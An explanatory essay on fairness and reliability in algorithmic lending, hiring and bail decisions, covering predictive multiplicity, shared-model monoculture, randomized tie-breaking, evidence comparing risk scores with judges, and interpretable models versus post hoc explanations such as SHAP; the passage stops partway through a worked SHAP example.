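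In the COMPAS data, the same study found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model the developer chose. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates the problem for risk scores with two models that perform almost equally well. One puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40%. A lender with a threshold of 20% would approve this person under the first model and refuse them under the second.

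Some people's predictions depend more on chance than others'. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) measures this by "self-consistency", the chance that two models trained in the same way on different samples of records give a person the same prediction. If 90% of such models would approve an applicant, the applicant's self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The minimum is 0.5, when the models are evenly split. A developer who trains only one model will not notice this variation. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add that including or removing one other person's record can radically change some people's predictions, perhaps because the data contain few people like them.

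Disagreement was less common in the Catalan prisons. Singh and Castillo built 78 possible replacements for RisCanvi, the risk tool these prisons have used since 2009. Two of the models, picked at random, gave a released prisoner the same prediction 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo also prove a formula showing that 78 models could agree only 54% of the time on average if each were wrong about 35% of people, which is roughly the error rate of similar models on this data.

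Still, about 30% of the prisoners received conflicting predictions from the 78 models, and most of them were close to the threshold. That is lower than the 44% in the COMPAS data, possibly because Singh and Castillo kept only models with small gaps in error rates between groups and did not let progress in rehabilitation raise anyone's score.

One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of several equally good models produces. This extends the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Prisoners also rarely know enough about a formula to show that an equally good one would have given them a lower score. Compared with single models of the same kind, the policy lowered the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%, so it would miss more people who reoffend. The result also depends on how many models the prison service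 includes, because adding a model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it.

### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The model learns to refuse people with that name, and a reliable Jamila loses a loan over a coincidence. Suppose the name is not standing in for race. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that the refusal does not in itself wrong her, but that it can become part of something that does:

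1. A refusal is arbitrary, in the relevant sense, if the lender's method serves the lender's own aims badly.
2. A lender does not owe it to applicants to pursue its own aims well.
3. So an arbitrary refusal does not in itself wrong the applicant.
4. Exclusion from a whole field of opportunity, such as credit or employment, limits a person's life so much that it requires a justification.
5. If every lender refuses someone for an arbitrary reason, the exclusion has no justification.
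6. So exclusion from the whole field can be wrong even if no single refusal is.

A model's decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of being lawless, because the model follows rules and usually gives identical applications identical scores. The first premise therefore defines arbitrariness narrowly. The second premise is easiest to accept for a small employer who hires only people who enjoy puns. This employer is foolish, but applicants have no right to a sensible employer. They may still have a complaint if the employer rejects them because of race or uses different criteria from those it advertised.

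The second premise is harder to accept for a large bank, because it implies that a bank wrongs nobody if it decides by tossing a coin. It is even less plausible for a court or parole board, which owes people a serious attempt at accuracy. But someone who rejects the premise can still accept the argument about exclusion. Creel and Hellman think even a shared model that serves lenders well may be hard to justify if the exclusion is severe, since profit is a weak reason for shutting a person out of credit altogether.

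### When every system fails the same person

Suppose ten lenders each refuse 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance is 20%. Each lender's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an auditor who checked the lenders one at a time would find no difference.

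Real markets fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem, since *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that models trained on the same data are more likely to fail the same people.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial systems that recognize speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text fail on the same inputs. On one set of spoken commands, Microsoft's system failed on 21.7% of recordings, IBM's on 25.9% and Google's on 47.2%. If the failures had been independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they did on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, joint failures were more common than if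 failures were independent. This may be because some inputs are harder than others, although the researchers had no trouble labeling a sample of faces that every system misread.

Improving one system did little to help the people whom all the systems had misclassified. On average, their cases made up 27% of the mistakes that an improved system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

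Language models that screen job applicants also tend to reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated employers with the same job description who each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each picked a quarter at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so their rejections may overlap more as models improve.

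In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models picked that candidate less than half the time. If the models' preferences had been independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, and 17.3% afterwards.

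Part of that increase may be reasonable, because the later stages also made the models respond more to qualifications, and a weak candidate can expect several employers to say no. But qualifications cannot explain the gap between older and younger candidates, since Bone and colleagues gave the same profiles different graduation dates. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones. The profiles were much shorter than real résumés, so the rates in actual hiring could be quite different.

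### Whether a shared model leaves more people out

The example of the ten lenders assumes that each will lend to everyone its model approves. Out of 1,000 good applicants, nearly all would get a loan somewhere if the lenders' mistakes were independent, but only 800 would if the lenders shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that such comparisons assume there are more opportunities when models differ. If there are 800 jobs for 1,000 candidates, 200 people will not get one, whichever models employers use. Even if employers share a model, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by another, since the first employer's runner-up may be the next employer's top choice.

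This reply is strong for hiring, where the number of vacancies is roughly fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending, but a lender that finds more good borrowers may be able to raise more money. A shared model might also exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent model will respond to new experience and qualifications, and that a mix of models can also keep excluding the same people. Their argument uses simplified markets, so researchers would need to follow real applicants over time to settle the question.

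Sharing a model can help some applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer had one job to fill. The people who were hired got jobs they liked more when all the employers used one model, because the top candidates could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the disadvantage for people who could not send many applications. Submitting 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when employers shared a model, but about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

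However, employers may lose from sharing a model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that overall decision quality can fall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. Separate evaluations contain different information, so one employer may spot a good candidate whom another missed. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, averaging the separate evaluations into one shared score gave better results than either keeping them separate or using a single algorithm, but someone would still have to pay for the separate evaluations.

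### Deciding by lottery

Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random among equally good models for each decision. Suppose five models each refuse a different 20% of good applicants, and each of the ten lenders picks one of the five at random for every application. Each lender still refuses 20% of good applicants, but a good applicant's chance of being refused by all ten falls from 20% with one shared model to about one in ten million.

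Drawing lots among the models helps only if they make different mistakes. If all five refuse the same 15% of good applicants, those people will be refused whichever model is drawn. The studies of joint failure suggest that this overlap is common. In the Catalan data, all 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, counting both correct and incorrect predictions. To help someone whom every model misjudges, the lender has to collect better information, such as rent records.

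Jain and colleagues go further and defend lotteries between applicants. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires giving someone a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one outright overrides the other's claim, while a lottery gives each a chance. Broome thinks a slightly weaker claim also deserves a chance, in proportion to its strength, so a patient with a 49% chance of survival should not automatically lose to one with a 51% chance.

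Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if someone with a far weaker claim won. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. With 400 applicants for 100 places, the top 50 would get places outright and the next 100 would draw lots for the remaining 50. The researchers tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When they selected the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those selected were in this group, and the partial lottery lowered the figure by only 0.8 points. In a separate simulation with more than two decision-makers, a loss of two points reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by over 20%.

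Hedden and Raghavan doubt that weaker candidates are owed a chance, since fairness may just require hiring the best one. They add that even if Broome is right that they are, a lottery can be less fair than choosing the stronger candidate outright. If the fair chances were 90% and 10%, giving the stronger candidate the job would come closer to them than tossing a coin would. This is a stronger objection to a crude lottery than to one weighted by good estimates of merit.

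The case for a lottery is strongest when an employer cannot tell which of two candidates is better, because the employer then loses little by drawing lots. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) accepts that hiring may need some arbitrariness to prevent candidates from getting the same outcome everywhere. But Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike random decisions, and a candidate who loses a draw learns nothing about how to do better next time.

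Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because courts must judge each defendant separately rather than divide a scarce good among competing claimants. If a judge drew lots between two equally accurate risk models, two 25-year-olds with identical records could serve different sentences, and the judge could not point to any difference between the two defendants.

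## Algorithms compared with human decision-makers

Judges who use no risk model may treat identical defendants differently, as would a judge who chose between two models at random for each defendant. Asylum judges who are randomly assigned similar cases reach very different decisions, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). In New York City, judges released White defendants before trial more often than Black defendants. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute two thirds of that gap to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

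Findings like these support a comparative defense of imperfect models. Somebody has to decide, so an institution should prefer a model that makes fewer or less biased mistakes than the people it would replace. This defense depends on a comparison that is hard to check, and it assumes that only the number and distribution of mistakes matter.

### Mistakes that leave no record

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases that defendant, just as a lender learns about repayment only from the loans it makes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Any comparison between a judge and a model therefore depends on assumptions about what the people the judge jailed would have done if released.

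Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 and jails the other 40 because they behaved erratically in the courtroom, behavior the files don't record. Twelve of the 60, or 20%, miss their court date. A researcher who sees only the files will assume that 20% of the jailed defendants, or eight people, would also have missed theirs. If erratic behavior is a real warning sign, 20 of the 40 might have done so. If a model were used to release all 100, there would then be 32 missed dates instead of the 20 the researcher predicted.

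Randomly assigning cases to judges partly solves this problem. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 randomly chosen defendants, and one releases 850 while the other releases 700. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 850 and removes the 150 whom the model rates as riskiest. That leaves 700 people to compare with the 700 whom the strict judge released, and the court has a record of what everyone in both groups did after release. The method can test only rules stricter than the lenient judge's. Researchers still have to guess what defendants jailed by even the most lenient judge would have done if released.

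### A simulation in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the best-known study in favor of algorithms, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past New York City arrests and simulated its decisions about pretrial release. Crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in crime. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

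The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and jailing low-risk people whose charge was serious. Stricter judges also jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of focusing on the riskiest defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did. This is probably because it copied their general approach but not their inconsistency from one case to the next.

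Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model make the decisions where such mistakes occur would be an improvement. Whether it should make all the decisions depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

### Judges who can overrule the score

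In practice, judges may ignore a risk score. Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response, but public safety did not detectably improve and incarceration did not fall.

In the 2019 version of the paper, offenders who scored just low enough for a recommendation of no prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above the cutoff. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. They were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age. If judges had always followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older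 defendants, but it actually rose by 4.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that many apparent prediction errors reflect differences in aims. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that a teenager deserves a shorter sentence. A study that scores judges only on predicting crime will count this as a mistake. The New York simulation reduced the problem by studying bail, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Even in bail decisions, though, judges may dislike jailing teenagers.

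Kentucky is a rare case where researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of advice. Judges there already received a rating of low, moderate or high risk when a new law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. McKay (2025) writes in *Who decides?* that 90% of cases in the preceding months had a low or moderate rating, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail.

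The law increased such decisions by about half. But it also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had ignored, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, attributes only part of the rise to the recommendation itself, which increased such decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She argues that official advice to be lenient let judges share the blame if a decision turned out badly. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have behaved well. Selective labels therefore give judges who can't share the blame a reason to be harsh.

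In a 2024 draft, Albright reported that the reform raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference arose mostly because judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the advice. If every judge had followed the advice, the racial gap would have been 3.3 points instead of 9.3. Stevenson's research on the same reform, as described by The Intercept (2020), found that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by early 2016.

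Results elsewhere are mixed. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that a large Texas county detained fewer people before trial after it adopted a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize a review of 22 observational studies that found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

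### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence on whether a score improves decisions comes from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge at a first hearing chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases people without a deposit. In a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases, the judge also saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and roughly eight facts about charges and criminal history.

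Randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees the score avoids much of the selective labels problem. Suppose cases are split at random into two halves of 1,000. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 return to court and 140 don't. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 590 return and 130 don't. Because the split is random, about the same number of people in each half would return if released. The judge released 30 more of these people with the score, so 30 fewer faced bail unnecessarily. With 10 fewer mistaken releases as well, the judge made 40 fewer mistakes overall. This difference can be calculated without knowing the total number of unnecessary bail decisions.

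In the real trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in the judge's mistakes. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it, so the advice changed few decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) suggested that the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men, with no substantial effect on racial differences. Both papers use interim data from a single county.

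The PSA did not decide any cases by itself in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, it clearly would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though a test from 2024 is weak evidence of how current models would do.

This result and the New York simulation's may not conflict, because the two studies compare different things. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. A stricter rule will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. The New York simulation held the number of people in jail constant, so it measured how well the model ranks defendants but not whether a county has set a sensible threshold. It also used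 a more complex model than most courts do. A court considering a tool would need evidence about both that tool's ranking and its threshold.

### Lending and hiring

Comparisons in lending have the same problem of missing outcomes, but researchers can avoid it for some loans. For many American mortgages, a government-backed company bears the risk of default and charges lenders a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers are in the same fee category, default risk gives the lender no financial reason to charge one of them more.

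Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this feature and found that Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest rates. They estimated that such gaps cost over $450 million a year. A widely quoted 2019 draft reported that online lenders, which rely on algorithms, discriminated about 40% less than lenders who met borrowers in person. In the published version, the gaps at online lenders were similar to those elsewhere for the main type of mortgage and smaller only for some federally insured loans. Discrimination persists without a loan officer if the pricing formula charges more wherever borrowers are less likely to shop around.

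Automation helped more with approvals during the pandemic, when the US government guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that small banks lent more often to Black-owned businesses after automating their application process. Because of the guarantee, differences in default risk are again unlikely to explain the change.

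Researchers can randomize more freely in hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. The last two increases are almost equal, so people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely as the others to still be employed after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

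Human recruiters still read the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the experiment shows that AI can gather useful evidence but doesn't show that it should make the decision. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how well AI selects candidates. About 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job went through either résumé screening or an AI-led interview, and those selected then met human interviewers who did not know which route they had taken. The interviewers passed 53% of the candidates from the AI route and 29% of those from the résumé route. Part of this difference may come from interviewing applicants early rather than from using AI, since a human interviewer would also learn more than a résumé shows.

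Neither trial shows that hiring software works in general. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) says that vendors have let outsiders audit their tools for bias but, as far as he knows, never for whether they predict job performance. One tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video.

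### Why a human reviewer may not help

A common compromise is to have a person decide after seeing a model's recommendation. This should work if the person has relevant information that the model lacks and can distinguish it from irrelevant impressions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look worse just for releasing more people.

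Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, these judges gave more weight than the weaker judges to mental health, drug problems and money, none of which the algorithm considered, and less weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges were more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent crime while on release.

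The same pattern appears in hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overruled a job test made worse hires.

Reviewers can also fail by agreeing with the model too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. When the advice was severely biased by race, they followed it about 90% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of such deference among judges, who may resist it because they have more experience and guard their independence. A rule that only requires a human reviewer therefore guarantees very little. An institution would have to measure whether its reviewers' changes improve decisions, and might then let only some reviewers overrule the model.

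### Whether some decisions need a human

Some people think a person should decide certain cases even if a model would make fewer mistakes. The philosopher Linda Eggert appeals to moral receptiveness, the capacity to recognize and respond to the moral claims of the person whose case it is. For example, a mother might have missed a court date because her child was in the hospital. Kentucky's 2011 scoring system added two points for a past failure to appear, whatever the reason. A judge who hears her explanation can see that it changes what she deserves as well as what she is likely to do.

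An engineer could add a question about emergencies, but no list of questions will anticipate every good reason. A language model could respond to an explanation the mother gave in her own words, so the inability to listen is no longer a convincing objection to all machines. Someone who shares Eggert's view could answer that producing an appropriate response is different from being moved by another person's situation. That answer depends on what language models are like inside, and it implies that the value of a human decision doesn't depend on anything the mother could observe.

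In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argues that automated government systems can deprive people of notice and a chance to be heard before they lose a benefit or a right. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. One of these rules caused the system to deny Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer. Because the system applied the same mistake across the state, it could harm more people than a biased caseworker in one office.

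Citron's argument supports a right to challenge a decision before someone who can change it, but it doesn't require a human to make every initial decision. A benefits office could let software approve clear cases and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. That caseworker must have time to investigate, whereas bail judges often decide in a few minutes. A hearing before a human who never changes the result would not satisfy Citron either.

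The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasizes what people lose by insisting on human judgment, arguing in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise (unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases) and may also reduce bias. If one judge would release a defendant and another in the same court would jail him, his freedom depends on which judge hears his case. The law professor Orly Lobel criticizes policymakers in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) for concentrating on the risks of AI without comparing it to the human decisions it would replace.

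If judges would wrongly jail 300 people and a model only 200, a right to a human decision would mean 100 more people wrongly jailed. Defenders of the right could propose letting each defendant choose, but a defendant may not know which procedure would serve him better, and the prosecutor has an interest in the result too. Consistency also has less value when the rule is wrong, as it was in Colorado. For a small loan, fewer mistakes seem more important than a human decision. With a prison sentence, the state is also blaming someone, and it is more plausible that a person who can understand the defendant's reasons should take responsibility for that.

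### Whether institutions should predict behavior at all

Comparing a model with a judge assumes that predicting a person's behavior is the right task. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption for many decisions. Predictive optimization is their term for using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They examine eight such uses and raise seven recurring objections, including poor measures of what matters, data from a different population, low accuracy, and the difficulty of challenging a prediction about something that hasn't happened yet.

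Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better risk model than Virginia's and found that theirs explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Both models could still sort many defendants into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. That may be enough to allocate places in a treatment program, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding how long a particular person stays in prison.

Another of the seven objections is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court can predict who will miss a hearing without knowing how to prevent it. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that text message reminders reduced missed court dates for minor offenses in New York City by about a fifth. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court. Jailing them all would prevent 40 missed dates but lock up 60 people who would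 have come. If reminders worked as well for this group, they would prevent about eight missed dates without jailing anyone. A study that compares only a model's and a judge's choices of whom to jail leaves out this option.

Narayanan adds that jailing people for what they might do is a form of "precrime", which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. This objection would apply even if the predictions were accurate, and equally accurate for every race. He also thinks hiring tools can demean applicants by making them perform for a machine, and employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid jobs, such as retail and call center work.

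One reply is that people still make predictions when they refuse to use a model. Bail law requires judges to consider whether a defendant will return, so a judge without a model will make a private guess, which may be worse and is harder to examine. Most of the seven objections also apply to that guess. Wang and colleagues might answer that a state could avoid both models and private guesses by releasing everyone charged with a minor offense and deciding the other cases by the seriousness of the charge. But this rule would also make errors, jailing some people who pose little danger and freeing some who pose a great deal. Its defenders must therefore show that avoiding individual predictions is worth those errors.

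The objection to prediction is weakest in lending. Lenders care about repayment itself, which their records measure fairly well, and they can hardly lend responsibly without estimating whether a borrower will be able to pay. The objection is strongest where the state uses a forecast to take away someone's liberty before trying a less harmful way to prevent what it fears.

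## Ways of explaining a model's decision and how faithful they are

Suppose a lender's model predicts that an applicant, Dana, has a 70% chance of default, and the lender refuses her because its threshold is 20%. Dana earns $30,000 a year, owes $22,000, made three late payments in the past year and has been in her job for two years. If the lender explains its decision to her, it can choose among several methods, some of which may not describe what the model did.

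### Secret models and complicated models

A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls both kinds black boxes. COMPAS is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if its owner published it. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights would remain opaque even if a bank published them all.

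Secrecy makes it harder to catch simple mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see the formula can't tell whether the error affected the score.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their models secret, since few customers would pay for a formula they could copy. Some people also fear that applicants would game a published model. Rudin answers that improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This is a good answer for late payments, where applicants improve their score by paying on time, but a poor one for facts that merely correlate with repayment. For example, applicants could imitate the style in which reliable borrowers fill in a form without becoming safer borrowers themselves. Rudin would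 blame the design of such a model rather than its publication.

### Models simple enough to follow

The most direct way to explain a prediction is to use a model that people can follow in the first place. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each fact contributes to the prediction. They regard this as a matter of degree that depends partly on the reader's training. A scorecard is near the simple end:

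| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Income below $40,000 | 1 |
| Two or more late payments in the past year | 2 |
| Debts above $20,000 | 1 |
| Five or more years in current job | −1 |

| Total points | 0 or less | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 4% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% |

Dana has four points and needs to get down to one. She can do this by losing the two points for late payments and improving on any one of the other three lines, or by improving on all three of those lines. If the late payments were a bank's mistake, she can also see that correcting the record would not be enough by itself, because it would leave her with a 25% risk.

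Rudin thinks institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of her reasons is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely accurate. If a simple model reproduced everything the black box did, the institution could use the simple model instead. If the simple model matches only 90% of the black box's decisions, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an applicant doesn't know whether theirs is.

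She also points out that officials often need to combine a score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and judges may not know this. A judge using a published scorecard could see the omission and allow for it.

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that a computer learned from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate the best interpretable model was.

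These proposals matter less if interpretable models are usually less accurate. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes more accurate models as generally less interpretable. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least for data with meaningful columns such as income and age.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little conflict between accuracy and simplicity. When outcomes are noisy, so that people with identical files behave differently, many models predict about equally well. Simple formulas can often approximate complicated ones, so a large set of good models will probably include a simple one. The argument applies to predicting loan repayment and crime, but not to recognizing objects in photographs, where there is little such noise because a picture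 of a chair always contains a chair.

Experiments suggest that the loss in accuracy depends on how simple the model has to be. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, tested a point scorecard on data about home-equity credit. They measured how often a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad borrower than to a randomly chosen good one. The scorecard did so 77.6% of the time, logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) 78.9%, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, 80.1%. Across four classification tasks, their scorecards averaged 17 rules, more than Dana's has.

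Older credit research found a larger gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that combinations of many models gained three to five points on the same measure in a 2015 comparison of 41 methods.

Newer interpretable methods do better than scorecards. An explainable boosting machine draws a separate curve for each fact, showing how the risk changes with income, for example, and adds the results. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which this method performed about as well as XGBoost. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared it with other methods on four large collections of datasets, most of which have nothing to do with credit. The figures are average accuracy:

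| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting | CatBoost (decision trees) | TabICLv2 (foundation model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Explainable boosting roughly matched the decision trees on two datasets. It made 14 to 51 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions than the foundation model, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables. The researchers limited every method to 1,600 training records, far fewer than a large bank has, so the gaps could be different in real lending.

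Eisenberg and colleagues also propose a compromise that uses the foundation model to find past cases similar to the applicant's, then fits a linear formula for that applicant. Its results came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of the foundation model's. Dana could check the arithmetic in her formula, but she could not see why the model had treated those borrowers as similar to her.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. A lender therefore has to try several to find the best one, which takes time, and a careless attempt will make a black-box model look more necessary than it is.

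Using a less accurate model can hurt borrowers as well as lenders. Some of its additional mistakes would be to refuse people who would have repaid, and those people might prefer a more accurate model they can't understand. Babic and Cohen accept that there is sometimes a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and want institutions to face it openly. COMPAS and the three rules are so close in accuracy that choosing the rules would sacrifice little.

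### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

If the lender keeps its black-box model, it can use a post hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after the model makes its prediction. The most common type is feature attribution, which assigns each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the output.

One popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing shared costs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice orders the car, it costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Each person's share is the average of the costs they add in the two cases, so Alice should pay $7.50 and Bob $12.50.

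For a prediction, the facts take the place of the passengers. Let *v*(*S*) be the average prediction when the method knows only the facts in the set *S* and fills in the rest from other applicants' files. With *n* facts, the Shapley value of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of facts that leaves out fact *i*, and |*S*| is the number of facts in the set. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when fact *i* is added to *S*, and the first bracket weights that change so that every order of adding the facts counts equally.

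Suppose the lender's black box uses only income and late payments. The average predicted risk is 0.20 with neither fact known, 0.35 with only Dana's income known, 0.40 with only her late payments known and 0.70 with both known. Each order gets a weight of one half:

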